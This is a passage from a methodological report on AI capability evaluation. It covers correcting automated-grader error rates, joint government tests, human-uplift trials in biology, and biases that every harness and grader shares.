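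Resampling can also produce the interval, without the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader that was right on 61 of 70 positive cases and 91 of 94 negative ones. It drew new values for both rates and a new sample of the data 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the interval from the spread of the results.

Very small samples make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The study's labelling form also showed people the grader's verdict, which may have biased their labels towards it. Labellers should not see the verdict before they decide.

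A grader's error rates are more useful than its average gap from human labels, because the gap changes with the true success rate. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in an agent's data, compared a GPT-4o-mini grader with human labels on 219 cases. The grader marked 23.7% of the attacks as successful, and people marked 27.9%. The gap was only about 4 points because the grader's errors partly cancelled out. It missed 40% of the successful attacks, but it also counted enough failures as successes to offset most of those misses. If 60% of the attacks had worked, a grader with the same error rates would have marked about 40% as successful.

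Even the error rates may not hold for a new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The grader was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones for Gemma, with an η − φ of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19. Estimating the rates separately for each model avoided the false confidence but widened the interval to −64 to +53.

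Because the correction divides by η − φ, an error in either rate shifts the result more when that difference is small. In the 41% example, a false-positive rate that is wrong by 2 points shifts the result by 1.5 points. If η − φ were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the same error would shift it by about 6 points. Fiedler advises evaluators to report η, φ and their difference for each model, with intervals. For a capability estimate, people should label a fresh sample of the new model's attempts, since its wrong answers may be more convincing than those of older models.

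### Joint tests by government institutes

Estimating the remaining biases requires an outside measurement. If this reference gives x_ref with standard error σ_ref, the bias of suite i is about x_i − x_ref, with standard error √(σ_i² + σ_ref²). A suite that gives 62 ± 3 against a reference of 70 ± 6 has an estimated bias of −8 ± 6.7 points, so an imprecise reference barely narrows the allowance for bias.

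Joint tests by governments are an obvious candidate for measuring the biases. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three such exercises published by the international network of government AI institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and finds none after that. The July exercise covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the institutes tested two models as agents across nine languages. Two other models graded the attempts, and people then checked them.

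These exercises have produced more advice than reference values. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an account of the July exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives understanding the methods priority over the scores. The human annotators in that exercise could consult the automated graders' verdicts, so their agreement with the graders may be too high. The network's *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators, recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample and testing the grader for bias.

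The closest thing to a government reference value is the pair of ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, one from CAISI alone and one from its joint test with AISI. The scores differ by only 2.6 points, but this small difference doesn't show how far both fall short of what the model could do.

A joint exercise would be more informative if each institute ran the same model and tasks in its usual harness, then graded the other institutes' stored attempts as well as its own. The network could then separate harness effects from grader effects, using attempts the institutes would have paid for anyway.

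### Human-uplift trials as references

A human-uplift trial randomly assigns people to attempt a task with or without AI and compares the results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a condition in which the AI works alone. This condition produces an ordinary suite score on the same tasks, which an analyst can compare with the results of people who had the model's help.

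The trials so far have had conflicting results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without, but on a long-form virology test, the models gave no advantage.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a different result for laboratory work. In this eight-week trial, mentioned at the start, 153 novices had either the internet alone or the internet and frontier models without safety classifiers. The researchers chose the models for their scores on relevant biology benchmarks. AI had no significant effect on whether participants completed the multi-stage work.

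If θ is the help a novice gets in a laboratory, high benchmark scores may therefore overstate it, and every suite of written questions could share that bias. But the trial is too small to measure the bias. If it had two equal groups and AI doubled the completion rate from 10% to 20%, it would have only about a 40% chance of finding a significant effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues find that earlier uplift studies often had too few participants, lacked control groups or used methods too different to compare. They propose fitting an equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, so that developers need new trials only for spot checks or when the predicted uplift is high. Fitting it requires trials on many models, and each trial can take months. For now, uplift trials are better for showing that a suite measures the wrong thing than for estimating how many points to adjust its scores by.

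### Biases common to every harness and grader

A crossed design measures differences, so it can't detect a bias that is the same in every cell. If every score in the made-up example were 8 points lower, the overall average would fall from 48 to 40, but the model effects, harness effects and interaction would stay the same.

While checking hard tasks, Shi and colleagues came across four from the GAIA2 benchmark in which the test software never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for. Every attempt timed out whatever the agent did, so results from different models and harnesses would have agreed perfectly, all with a score of zero. Human reviewers found the fault, and they rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks they examined as broken.

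Adding graders and items can make a score more repeatable without making it much more accurate. Anand tested this on summaries that human experts had also scored. Going from one grader and 10 items to nine graders and 50 items raised the reliability of the scores from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and the graders remained poor at picking out the experts' top three systems.

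Task wording is another possible source of bias. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a benchmark usually has one wording for each question, and that wording, settings and context shift a model's score systematically. Evaluators can vary the wording like any other part of a suite. But to recover the model's underlying ability, Jo and Wilson have to assume that the shifts average to zero over all natural wordings, and the scores alone can't confirm that.

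The analyst should therefore keep a separate row in the bias table for the bias that all the harnesses and graders share, with a correlation of 1 between suites. To help estimate its size, evaluators can take an open-weight model that they tested a year ago, rerun it on the same tasks in the best current harness, and see how far all the original scores fell short. This gives a minimum shortfall for that model, since the current harness may fall short too. The shortfall for a new model could be quite different because models and harnesses interact.
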